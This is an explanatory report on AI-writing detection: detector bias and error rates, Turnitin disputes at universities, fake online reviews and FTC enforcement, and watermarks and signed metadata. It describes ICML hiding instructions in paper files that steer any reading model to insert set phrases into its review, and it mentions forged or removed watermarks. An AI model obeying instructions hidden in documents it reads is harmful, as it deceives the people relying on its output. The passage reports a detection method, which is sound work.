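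The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native writers. Schnell notes that 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average rate fell to 11.6%. The AI help made the essays look more human because the detectors relied on perplexity, and a richer vocabulary is less predictable.

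Jiang and colleagues got a very different result with essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to US graduate schools. The detectors they built for that exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Schnell explains that Liang and colleagues tested existing detectors on writing from other sources, while Jiang and colleagues developed and tested theirs on essays of one standardized kind. A university that buys a detector is closer to the situation Liang and colleagues tested, so it most needs to know how current commercial products perform on writing they weren't built for.

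Recent results for the best products are reassuring. In the admissions study, the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants and those who had taken an English test no more often than others. But these people were applying to a competitive program and may write better English than many undergraduates. Weaker methods still fail badly. Log-rank, the simple statistical method, flagged every human manuscript in the test by Park and colleagues.

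The evidence on autistic writers is harder to apply to current products because *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, a model from the same year.

Even a detector with no bias against non-native writing can flag non-native writers more often, because they have more reason to ask a model for help with their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After a model rewrote them to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model was told to do more than correct grammar, so a student who uses one only to fix verb endings would probably be flagged less often.

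In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If the detector is as unbiased between the two groups as it was on the older essays, most of that gap reflects a difference in AI use. Strict enforcement would still have penalized a much larger share of international applicants. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the program has a good reason to forbid help with English, which measuring the detector can't settle.

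Flag rates also differ by discipline. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. The paper links higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary, and warns universities to expect more flags outside the sciences. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so theology's usual style can't fully explain the difference. Theologians may use AI more to write abstracts, or the symbols and numbers in chemistry abstracts may make AI use harder to detect.

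### Turnitin's error rates

Turnitin has more than 16,000 customers, so its errors probably affect more students than those of any other detector. According to UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, the program splits a paper into overlapping segments, scores each one and shows the instructor the average. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* gives separate error rates for documents and sentences. Turnitin wrongly flags fewer than 1% of fully human documents, if only scores of 20% or more count as flags. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports a rate of about 4% for single sentences.

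In a human essay of 100 sentences, a 4% false positive rate per sentence means the detector wrongly highlights about four. If the errors were independent, almost every such essay would have at least one, but the chance of 20 or more would be below one in ten million. So if anything close to 1% of human essays score above 20%, the errors must cluster, with the detector wrongly flagging much of what certain students write.

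Turnitin has reduced the number of errors that instructors see. In 2023 it raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it combines sentences at the beginning and end of a paper, where many errors occurred. Since July 2024 a score below 20% has appeared only as an asterisk, with no highlighted text, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide.

The company supports its 1% claim with a test on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT, which Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) describes. That sample is large enough to measure the rate very precisely, yet Turnitin says only that it is below 1%. The exact rate matters to a university because 0.9% would produce 90 times as many false accusations as 0.01%.

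Independent tests are much smaller. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through Turnitin, some human, some generated and some mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the human essays, but even if all 81 had been human, that result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. On mixed essays, its scores were unreliable measures of how much text was AI-generated. Turnitin often overstated the AI share when it was between 15% and 40%, and consistently understated it above 70%. A rule that opens a case at a score of, say, 60% would therefore treat students differently for reasons unrelated to how much they had used AI.

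Turnitin can also miss generated papers altogether. Researchers gave it 40 papers that a deep-research version of GPT-4o wrote in full. Turnitin scored 21 of them at 0% and marked the other 19 with an asterisk. Pangram's average score on the same papers was 86%. Of 40 human theses from before ChatGPT, Turnitin scored 37 at 0% and gave the other three an asterisk. In that test, a low Turnitin score was no evidence that a student had written the work.

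### Vanderbilt's calculation

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university had submitted about 75,000 papers in a year, and at Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, about 750 of them could have been wrongly flagged, according to GradPilot's *AI detector false positive rates compared*. This calculation assumes that humans wrote every paper, which was close to the truth at the time.

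If a fifth of the papers were AI-generated, as Turnitin's recent US figure suggests, 60,000 would be human-written. The table also shows the risk for a student who writes 40 papers over a degree, assuming errors are independent.

| False-positive rate | Human papers wrongly flagged a year | Students flagged at least once in 40 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 0.4% |

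If errors cluster, fewer students would be wrongly flagged than the last column shows, but some would be flagged repeatedly. At a false positive rate of 1%, Vanderbilt's decision is easy to defend. At 0.1%, which the best detectors now reach for their strictest labels, there would be 60 wrong flags a year, few enough for staff to investigate each one carefully if they could tell which flags to doubt.

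Correct flags would outnumber false ones. If the detector caught 95% of the 15,000 generated papers, it would flag 14,250 of them a year. UK universities proved nearly 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, three times as many as the year before, according to Academic Jobs. Turnitin's figures for the seven months to April 2026 imply that about 206,000 UK papers scored above 80%. Some of those students had permission to use AI, and the periods differ. Still, universities punish only a small fraction of what a detector would flag, so who gets punished depends mostly on which instructors choose to check.

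### Accusations, dismissals and appeals

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, though it later said that total was substantially overstated. It dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigation, including every case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. Some students had to hand over handwritten notes and internet search histories to defend themselves. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

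A quarter is far more than the published error rates would predict. If 10% of papers were generated, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would be wrong in about 9% of its flags. Turnitin may have made more mistakes on these students' work than it claims, or staff may have referred papers for other reasons. The investigators may also have dismissed cases against students who had used AI because they couldn't prove it. We can't tell from the dismissal rate which of these explanations is right. A confirmed case doesn't prove that the accusation was right either, since an innocent student may lose because they can't produce notes.

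In England and Wales, a student who has exhausted a university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, an ombudsman. It checks whether the university followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision, but doesn't rehear the case. It upheld some of the AI complaints it summarized in 2025 and rejected others. Universities there usually decide misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the accusation must be more likely true than not. Where more than half of all essays contain AI text, the base rate alone would meet that standard for every student, so a fair panel needs evidence about the particular essay.

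Courts have looked for the same kind of evidence. In November 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to change the grade of a student it had punished for using AI in a history project. A detector had flagged the work, but the work also cited books that don't exist, and its revision history showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. In early 2026 a New York court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a first-year student it had disciplined after Turnitin flagged an essay, because the decision had no valid basis.

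The University of Cape Town followed Vanderbilt and stopped using Turnitin's AI scores in October 2025, and Curtin University in Perth did so in January 2026. Australia's higher education regulator has told universities that they can't reliably detect AI use in unsupervised work and should redesign their assessments. Many large universities in the US and UK caution staff against detectors without forbidding them, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which also cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. Even after a university cancels its subscription, an instructor can paste an essay into a free website whose error rate nobody has checked, and the student may never find out.

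### AI-written peer reviews

Academics face similar questions about their own writing. Pangram's developers ran their detector on about 75,800 peer reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They classed 21% as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half. A reviewer who wrote notes in Chinese and had a model turn them into English could fall into the second group, as could one who asked a model what was wrong with the paper.

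False flags matter less in these totals than in a classroom. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 60 of the 60,000 other reviews, compared with nearly 16,000 reviews classified as AI-generated. For decisions about a paper, though, knowing whether AI wrote a review is a poor substitute for reading it. The person overseeing the paper can check whether the review's criticisms are true, and a careless human review does the same damage as a careless AI-generated one.

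The organizers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used a different kind of evidence in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper's file for any model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They had drawn the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by chance. This method caught 506 reviewers, and the conference rejected 497 papers connected with them.

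This method tests whether somebody gave the paper to a model, so it doesn't depend on writing style or put non-native writers at greater risk. It is also unlikely to catch reviewers who only use a model to polish a draft review, since the draft doesn't contain the hidden instruction. Because these reviewers had accepted an explicit ban, the organizers didn't have to argue about what counted as misconduct. Teachers could hide instructions in assignments too, but many students would have a legitimate reason to give a model the assignment text, and some blind students would hear the instruction through a screen reader.

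### A flag as one piece of evidence

People who favor detectors point out that instructors form suspicions anyway. The program in the admissions study didn't screen essays with software, yet each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point drop in the chance of admission after the researchers adjusted for about 400 characteristics. For the typical applicant who used AI, the drop was about 3.5 points.

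To test how well readers could recognize AI writing, the researchers gave five admissions officers a set of 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers' ratings imply that they suspected about 71% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. GPTZero's strictest label has a false positive rate of 0.3%. An applicant whose human-written essay sounds like AI would probably be safer with that detector than with these readers, and could contest a recorded flag but not a reader's private impression.

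*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training and responsible use over bans. It acknowledges that detectors perform poorly on short answers and on essays that a student and a model wrote together. It also recommends that institutions agree on how to use detectors, so that the consequences of a flag don't depend on the instructor. Turnitin's Josh Johnston likewise describes a flag as a way to start a conversation between teacher and student.

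Suppose Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers include 15,000 generated ones, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 14,850. The university asks each student whose paper was flagged to explain it in a 15-minute conversation, and penalizes only those who can't. If 95% of the students who wrote their own papers can explain them, and 20% of those who didn't can too, the number of wrongly punished students is 30, compared with 600 if every flagged student were punished. About 2,850 of the flagged generated papers escape punishment, and the conversations take around 3,700 hours. The percentages for the conversation are invented, and nervous students who wrote their own papers might pass much less than 95% of the time.

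That calculation also shows the proposal's main weakness. The 600 innocent students still have to defend themselves. Instructors who know that 96% of flags are correct may go into the conversation expecting guilt and treat hesitation as a confession. Sam Illingworth, a professor at Edinburgh Napier University, objects to the whole approach and told Times Higher Education that teachers should start from trust.

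Detectors also affect students who never face an accusation. In the UK survey, 42% named the fear of being accused of cheating as a reason to use AI less, down from 53% a year earlier. That may be the deterrence universities want, but one student who doesn't use AI to write described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays" in case they set off a detector. False-positive rates don't measure this harm to students who change their own honest writing to avoid being flagged.

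### Oral exams, supervised writing and drafting records

The alternatives to AI detectors are meant to establish how a student produced the work, or whether the student can do it unaided. They don't rely on guesses from the finished text, but each has drawbacks.

A 15-minute oral exam on every one of 75,000 papers would take 18,750 hours a year, or roughly eleven full-time staff. Adding a second examiner, and ten minutes for each examiner to prepare for each exam, would raise that to 62,500 hours, or about 37 staff. The exam shows whether a student understands the argument, which is often what the grade should reflect. But it favors confident speakers, is hard to grade anonymously, and can penalize students who stammer or need more time to think in a second language.

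Supervised writing takes less staff time. If each paper became a two-hour session with one supervisor for 40 students, supervision would take 3,750 hours, and the sessions would also need rooms and computers. This format works best for skills that students can show in a short time, because nobody can research a subject, revise a draft three times or follow up a surprising source in two hours. Several students in the UK survey complained that their university had made exams or assignments harder in response to AI.

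Students can still write at home if they keep a drafting record. They can use a program that stores each revision, as in the Hingham case, or one that also logs their use of AI, such as Turnitin's Clarity. Staff need to review the records only when a question arises. But the university gains a detailed log of how each person works, and students who write on paper or in another program have less evidence to offer. A record also can't prove where the ideas came from, because a student can type out text from another screen. Records are more useful for clearing students than for convicting them, since a week of false starts and rewritten paragraphs would be tedious to fake, while a short record may only mean that the student drafted elsewhere.

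Stephenson and Armstrong recommend setting AI-free assessments alongside others that expect students to use AI. The University of Sydney's policy makes a similar division. It supervises some assessments closely enough to exclude AI, and for the rest it generally lets students use AI and teaches them to use it well. In the second group, a detector's flag no longer shows a violation. The remaining difficulty is making the supervised assessments a large enough part of the degree to certify what a graduate can do without help.

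## Fake reviews and AI-written reviews

Someone choosing a hotel cares whether the reviewer stayed there and described the stay truthfully, and much less whether a chatbot fixed the sentences. An honest review can be written by hand, or it can be AI-polished, as when a guest gives a chatbot a few notes and posts the paragraph it returns. A fake review can also be written by hand, as when a hotel owner praises the place under an invented name, or it can be generated, as when the owner has a model produce fifty such reviews.

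An AI detector groups a guest who used a chatbot to write an honest review with an owner who generated fifty fakes. It also groups owners who type their own fakes with guests who type honest reviews. To remove fakes, a site needs to distinguish guests from owners.

### When most AI-written reviews are honest

Yelp, a US site where people review local businesses, bars reviewers from using outside AI tools to write reviews, even about places they have visited. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, bans reviews that materially misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, including AI-generated ones, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). A customer who uses an outside AI tool to polish a truthful review breaks Yelp's rule but not the FTC's.

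Suppose a site receives 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 are fake. That share matches a 2023 UK government study, which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake (cited in Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*). The other figures are invented. One in six honest customers uses a model to write the review, and so do 40% of the people who write fakes. The site's detector flags 90% of AI-written reviews and 1% of handwritten ones.

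| Kind of review | Number | Flagged | Yelp's rule | FTC's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, handwritten | 7,500 | 75 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Honest, AI-polished | 1,500 | 1,350 | Banned | Allowed |
| Fake, handwritten | 600 | 6 | Banned | Banned |
| Fake, generated | 400 | 360 | Banned | Banned |

Of the 1,791 reviews the detector flags, 95% are AI-written but only 20% are fake. If the site deletes them all, it loses about one in six of its honest reviews (1,425) and keeps 634 fakes. The share of reviews that are fake falls only from 10% to 7.7%.

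Even a perfect detector would remove all 1,500 honest AI-polished reviews and leave all 600 handwritten fakes. If all 1,000 fakes were AI-generated, most AI-written reviews would still be honest once more than 1,000 of the 9,000 honest customers (about 11%) used a model. A flag still doubles the chance that a review is fake, from 10% to 20%, so it could be useful as one of many signals in a filter.

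There are reasonable arguments for Yelp's stricter rule. A customer may type "good soup, slow service" into an AI tool and get back a paragraph that describes a waiter who never existed. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026), which treats customers who use AI to write or improve their own reviews as a separate case, raises the concern that software will learn less about people's tastes from text they did not write themselves. But the rule also excludes truthful customers who struggle to write in the site's language, and readers lose what those customers know.

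### Fake and AI-written shares on large sites

Review sites publish counts of what they remove, usually once a year. Trustpilot, a Danish site for reviews of companies, removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024 (TechInformed, *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*), when users posted 61 million reviews (SalesTechStar, *Trustpilot Trust Report*). The travel site Tripadvisor had 2.7 million fakes among 31.1 million submissions (CNBC, *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*) and removed more than 200,000 AI-written reviews (Loyalty360, *Tripadvisor’s Unveils Findings From Its 2025 Transparency Report*). Yelp has published figures for 2025, and so has Google (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*).

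| Site | Reviews submitted | Removed | What the removals cover | Filtered or removed as AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million (7%) | Fake reviews | No figure |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million (9%) | Fake reviews | Over 200,000 (0.6%) |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million | About 2.4 million (11%) | Any breach of the site's rules | Nearly 500,000 (2.3%) |
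| Google Maps, 2025 | About 1.3 billion | 292 million (23%) | Any breach of the site's rules | No figure |

Google's 23% is not comparable with Trustpilot's 7%, because Google's figure includes genuine customers' reviews that broke other rules. Yelp's removals rose from 3% of reviews in 2024, according to its earlier report. Much of that increase probably has little to do with reviews of restaurants or plumbers, because Yelp also removes the reviews of any account it closes, and in 2025 it closed more than 889,800 accounts that advertised fake airline phone support.

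Trustpilot's removals of fake reviews rose to 7.8 million in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility*. The rise could come from more fakes, better detection or a wider definition of a fake review. Tripadvisor's count more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, and CNBC mentions both a stricter policy and a stronger detection system.

All of these counts leave out the fakes that got through, so the true shares are higher unless the sites also remove many honest reviews. On the sites that publish a figure, AI-written reviews are a small minority, so even a low false positive rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. If Yelp's detector scored all 22 million reviews and wrongly flagged 1% of the handwritten ones, about 217,000 of its nearly 500,000 flags, or 43%, would be on handwritten reviews. At 0.1%, the share would be 4%. At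 2.4%, the highest rate that Jabarian and Imas found for a commercial detector on reviews, wrong flags would exceed the total that Yelp reports, so Yelp either uses a stricter threshold or runs the detector on only some reviews. Tripadvisor must do the same, since wrongly flagging 1% of its submissions would produce 311,000 flags, more than it reports.

Many reviews are also shorter than the ones in that test, which makes them harder to classify. Meng and colleagues found that Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products average 30 words, and one in ten has fewer than four.

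### How researchers learn which reviews are fake

Fake reviews look like real ones, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. One source is a site's own filter. In a 2016 study of Yelp reviews of Boston restaurants, Luca and Zervas treated the reviews that Yelp had filtered, about 16%, as a proxy for fakes. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more filtered positive reviews, chains had fewer, and restaurants facing more competition from similar independent ones had more filtered negative reviews. The pattern fits the incentives, since a new café gains more from five good reviews than a famous chain does. But this method can't detect the fakes that the filter misses, and some of the pattern could come from the filter itself if it is more likely to flag reviews by the kinds of people who review small restaurants.

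He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, directly observed the market in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. They found about 23 such groups a day in 2020, each with an average of 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. A seller would post a picture of a product, and a member would buy it on Amazon, leave a five-star review and get a refund through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. Research assistants picked about 1,500 products at random from these posts, and the team compared them with 2,714 competing products from Amazon's search results.

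This gives much firmer evidence than a filter does. The reviewers had bought the products, so a check of purchase records would have passed them all. Many may have liked the products, but the seller had paid for the five-star ratings. The comparison group is the weak point because some of the competitors may also have bought reviews somewhere the researchers weren't looking.

Meng and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more, with instructions to vary the length, use some slang and make occasional typos. Then 288 people in the UK judged all 50 reviews and were right 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the generated reviews fake and 34.2% of the real ones. If one review in ten were generated, a review that one of these readers called fake would have a 10.4% chance of being generated, barely higher than the 10% chance for a review picked at random.

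People were especially likely to doubt glowing reviews, whether real or generated, so generated negative reviews are easier to pass off as real than generated positive ones.

Seven language models did worse, on average calling 9% of the generated reviews fake and 17% of the real ones. A review they flagged was therefore less likely to be generated than one they judged real. The o1 model recognized its own reviews in 1 of 75 attempts. These were general-purpose chatbots from early 2025, asked a plain question. The purpose-built detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested did far better on reviews, though those reviews were longer and the generated ones imitated real reviews less carefully.

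Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effects of AI without classifying individual reviews. Their data covered 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. About 60% were verified, meaning that Trustpilot could link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers reasoned that AI-generated fakes would mostly be unverified, so they compared verified and unverified reviews in the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI had cut prices or released a model.

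Verified reviews barely changed. Relative to them, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars, their one-star share rose by 0.34 percentage points and their five-star share fell by 0.46 points. New models, not price cuts, accounted for the change. The paper interprets this as companies using the new models to attack competitors, but acknowledges that Trustpilot's filter may instead catch self-praise more often than attacks.

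Another explanation is that better chatbots made it easier for annoyed customers to write complaints, in which case the extra reviews would be honest but AI-polished. The data can't separate the two explanations. The effect is also small, about one extra one-star review for every 300 unverified ones, and it measures only the response to each new model, not the total share of reviews that AI writes.

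Most earlier evidence suggests that businesses use fake reviews mainly to praise themselves. Businesses promoting themselves accounted for 54% of the fraud that Tripadvisor (2025) found in 2024, and He and colleagues observed sellers buying only positive reviews. They suggest this is because a seller who orders a fake negative review must cover the full price of the competitor's product, which the reviewer has to buy first. On Trustpilot, an unverified reviewer doesn't have to buy anything.

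### Signals that don't depend on wording

He and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on different evidence about each product and tested it on products it had not seen.

| Evidence | AUC | Review buyers caught | Other products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers shared with other products | 0.89 | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.87 | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.86 | 56% | 7% |
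| Images | 0.59 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything together | 0.93 | 83% | 12% |

The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Among other things, they measured how often the products linked to a given product were also linked to one another. Amazon has millions of customers, so a lamp and a blender usually share few reviewers. Sellers who buy reviews find reviewers in the same Facebook groups, so their products share more reviewers and form dense clusters.

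Detection based on the words did nearly as well by AUC, with a lower false-positive rate, but the fake reviews in that market were written by people in 2019 and 2020. A model can now rewrite a review in seconds until it passes a filter that has learned which phrases are suspicious. Checks for spelling, copied sentences and suspiciously similar lengths have the same weakness, and so do checks of photographs, which models can now generate too.

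Purchase records remain more reliable when AI writes the reviews. Suppose a seller wants 100 reviews of a $20 gadget. Refunding the buyers costs $2,000 plus fees, whoever writes the text. At two minutes a review, a model would save the reviewers a little over three hours of typing in total, which hardly changes the cost of the scheme. On a site that accepts reviews from anyone, typing was most of the work, and a model removes nearly all of it. AI-written reviews therefore do the most damage on sites that don't check for a purchase.

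Networks are harder to disguise because avoiding one trace creates another. If a fraudster reuses accounts, the products they review become linked. If every review comes from a fresh account, the business ends up with unusually many first-time reviewers. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, by the British consumer organization Which?, describes a business rated 4.9 on Trustpilot from 974 reviews, where 91% of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot already had an alert on the business for misleading behavior.

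There is little network evidence about a new product. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) warns that organized groups can quickly dominate a product's first reviews, misleading both shoppers and later detection. Products also come and go every day, so the network keeps changing.

Timing is a partly reliable sign of fake reviews. A burst of praise after months of silence is suspicious, but a script can spread generated reviews over several weeks. Timing works well for catching crowds, who don't coordinate to avoid detection. When a business goes viral, people who have never been there rush to review it, and Yelp may stop new posts for a while. Yelp removed more than 80,000 reviews in such cases in the US in 2025. An AI detector would miss any that people wrote themselves.

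Evidence of payment is the strongest, because it documents the deal. Yelp's staff infiltrate groups where people trade reviews, and the company put 128 public alerts on business pages in 2025 after receiving evidence that someone had offered incentives for reviews. It placed another 363 after detecting many suspicious positive reviews from one internet address or from people who might belong to a review-trading group. Tripadvisor linked 360,000 removed reviews to programs in which businesses reward their own staff for praise, and warned about 9,000 businesses over incentives. AI models don't make these arrangements easier to hide, but finding them takes human investigators, and Yelp's 128 alerts are few compared with 22 million reviews.

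None of these signals is enough on its own to accuse a business. In the study of Amazon products, sellers had bought fake reviews for more than a third of the products in the sample. If they had done so for only one in ten, 56% of the products flagged by the best classifier would be false positives.

### Honest reviews that sites remove

Filters also misjudge real customers, and some of the signals above fit certain customers as well as fake reviewers. For example, a person who joins Yelp to thank a plumber and never returns looks like a paid reviewer with a new account. Yelp's software uses a user's activity along with hundreds of other signals, and in 2025 it did not recommend 17% of reviews, about 3.7 million. Those reviews are not necessarily fake, because the software also holds back reviews with too little detail.

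Small businesses lose most when a filter holds back honest reviews, as new senders do with email filters. A café with eight five-star reviews and two one-star reviews, all honest, averages 4.2. If the filter holds back four of the five-star reviews because their writers are new, the average drops to 3.7. A hotel with 1,000 reviews in the same proportions would still average 4.2 after losing four five-star reviews.

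The owner of that café has little recourse on Yelp, because no employee, business owner or reviewer can override the software's decision for a particular business. Yelp says this avoids conflicts of interest. That is a reasonable concern, since people would distrust a site that took money from businesses and also adjusted their reviews by hand. But it also means nobody can correct an error, even when the café has the customer's receipt.

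Receipts and bookings would make good evidence in an appeal because they help show whether the visit happened, and customers can easily provide them. But if a site removes a review for being AI-written, an honest reviewer who appeals has to prove that no chatbot helped, which is close to impossible for a 30-word review.

In their announcements, Yelp and Google report how many reviews they removed but not how many of those removals were mistakes. If a site like Trustpilot received 61 million reviews in a year, 10% of them fake, and wrongly removed 1% of the honest ones, it would remove about 550,000 honest reviews. Those would make up only 12% of the total if the site removed 4.5 million reviews.

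Small businesses also suffer from the fakes that sites miss. Some scammers post one-star reviews and then demand payment to take them down. Samantaray says Google now tries to stop these reviews before they appear, and that after a spike it removes the fakes, alerts the owner and pauses new reviews. The pause protects the business but also stops real customers from posting until Google lifts it.

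### The US rule and its enforcement

The FTC's rule against fake reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, reviews by insiders who don't disclose the connection, and company-run sites that pose as independent. Companies may not suppress bad reviews through threats or selective display, and selling fake followers is banned too. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. *Seeing Stars* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule's main advantage for the FTC is that the agency can seek those penalties directly in federal court.

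By the end of 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of its Consumer Review Rule in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That case was against Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities with false claims about earnings. On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the letters followed consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves, and cited conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

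Two larger cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and vendors and of giving customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its owners have to pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented local repair firms and filled their pages with praise from its owners, employees and relatives and with reviews it had bought. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* notes that this complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule.

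The biggest settlement involving reviews came on November 24, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million without admitting liability. The FTC had accused Shein of misleading customers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton, and the order forbids it to suppress negative reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The article doesn't mention the 2024 rule, so the payment may rest on the FTC's older powers against deception.

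The public accounts of these cases describe employees, relatives, free products and invented firms. None of the cases depends on showing that a model wrote a review, so the FTC doesn't have to defend a detector's error rate in court. This approach suits a rule about the reviewer's experience. Still, a handful of cases in two years can deter only a few of the people behind the 2.7 million fake reviews that Tripadvisor caught in one year.

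In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of letting subscribers generate false reviews, and the resulting order banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. LexBlog reports that the FTC set the order aside on the day it sent the ten warning letters, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The ban would have stopped restaurant owners from generating fake praise with Rytr, but also diners from using it to write about real meals.

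## What watermarks, signed records and verified identities can add

A purchase record helps a review site because it is evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of the review. Songs, essays and pictures have no comparable evidence unless somebody records how they were made. The company behind a generator can hide a watermark in its output, software can attach signed metadata to a file, and creators can declare what they did. A platform can also check who owns an account, which doesn't show how a particular work was made but makes limits and bans harder to escape.

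### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a generator's output that a program with the right key can find. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the one in its newer Claude models, a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, often choosing at random among several that would do about equally well. With the watermark, the random numbers for these choices come from a secret key combined with the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether a text's words match the result.

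In a simplified version of the watermark, the model draws two candidate words at each step instead of one. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a 0 or a 1, which looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. The model keeps the candidate with the 1, or either candidate if they tie. When the two candidates are different words, the chosen word has a 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time for words from a person or another model. After 16 such choices, watermarked text has about 12 ones, and unmarked text has at least that many about 4% of the time. After 100 choices, watermarked text has about 75 ones, and unmarked text has at least that many about 3 times in 10 million. The real system repeats this selection many times for each word.

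Formulaic English and writing in a second language don't raise the watermark score, because the score of text written without the model depends on chance. The company can also calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from a collection of human works, which are getting harder to identify.

A match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't separate text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If someone asks Claude only to correct grammar, nearly all the words remain theirs and the mark may be too weak to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an essay that a student wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate gets the same mark as one Claude wrote from a one-line prompt. Text without the mark may still be AI-generated, since other companies' models use other keys or no watermark.

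Generators watermark pictures and sound by making tiny changes to the pixels or the audio signal. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, describe an artist who generates a first concept and then paints over it. A durable watermark would still attribute the finished picture to the model, while a fragile one would disappear, leaving no trace of the model's part. They also cite researchers who forged watermarks on human work. People can often remove a watermark on purpose, and ordinary editing can destroy one by accident.

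Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all let the public check files for their marks. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reports that each checker recognizes only its own company's output, even though OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID. A platform that wants to find every marked upload therefore has to run many checks.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a record inside a file of how it was made. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program writes statements about an image, such as which tool produced it and what edits followed. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone changed the file. It signs both with a private key, and a certificate ties that key to a company. Software that opens the file recalculates the hash and checks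 the signature and the certificate. When someone edits the image, a program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry.

Signed records work much like the signatures on email. They show who vouches for a statement, but the statement may still be false. Some cameras sign each photograph as they take it, which can support a claim of human work. But in September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera hadn't taken. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

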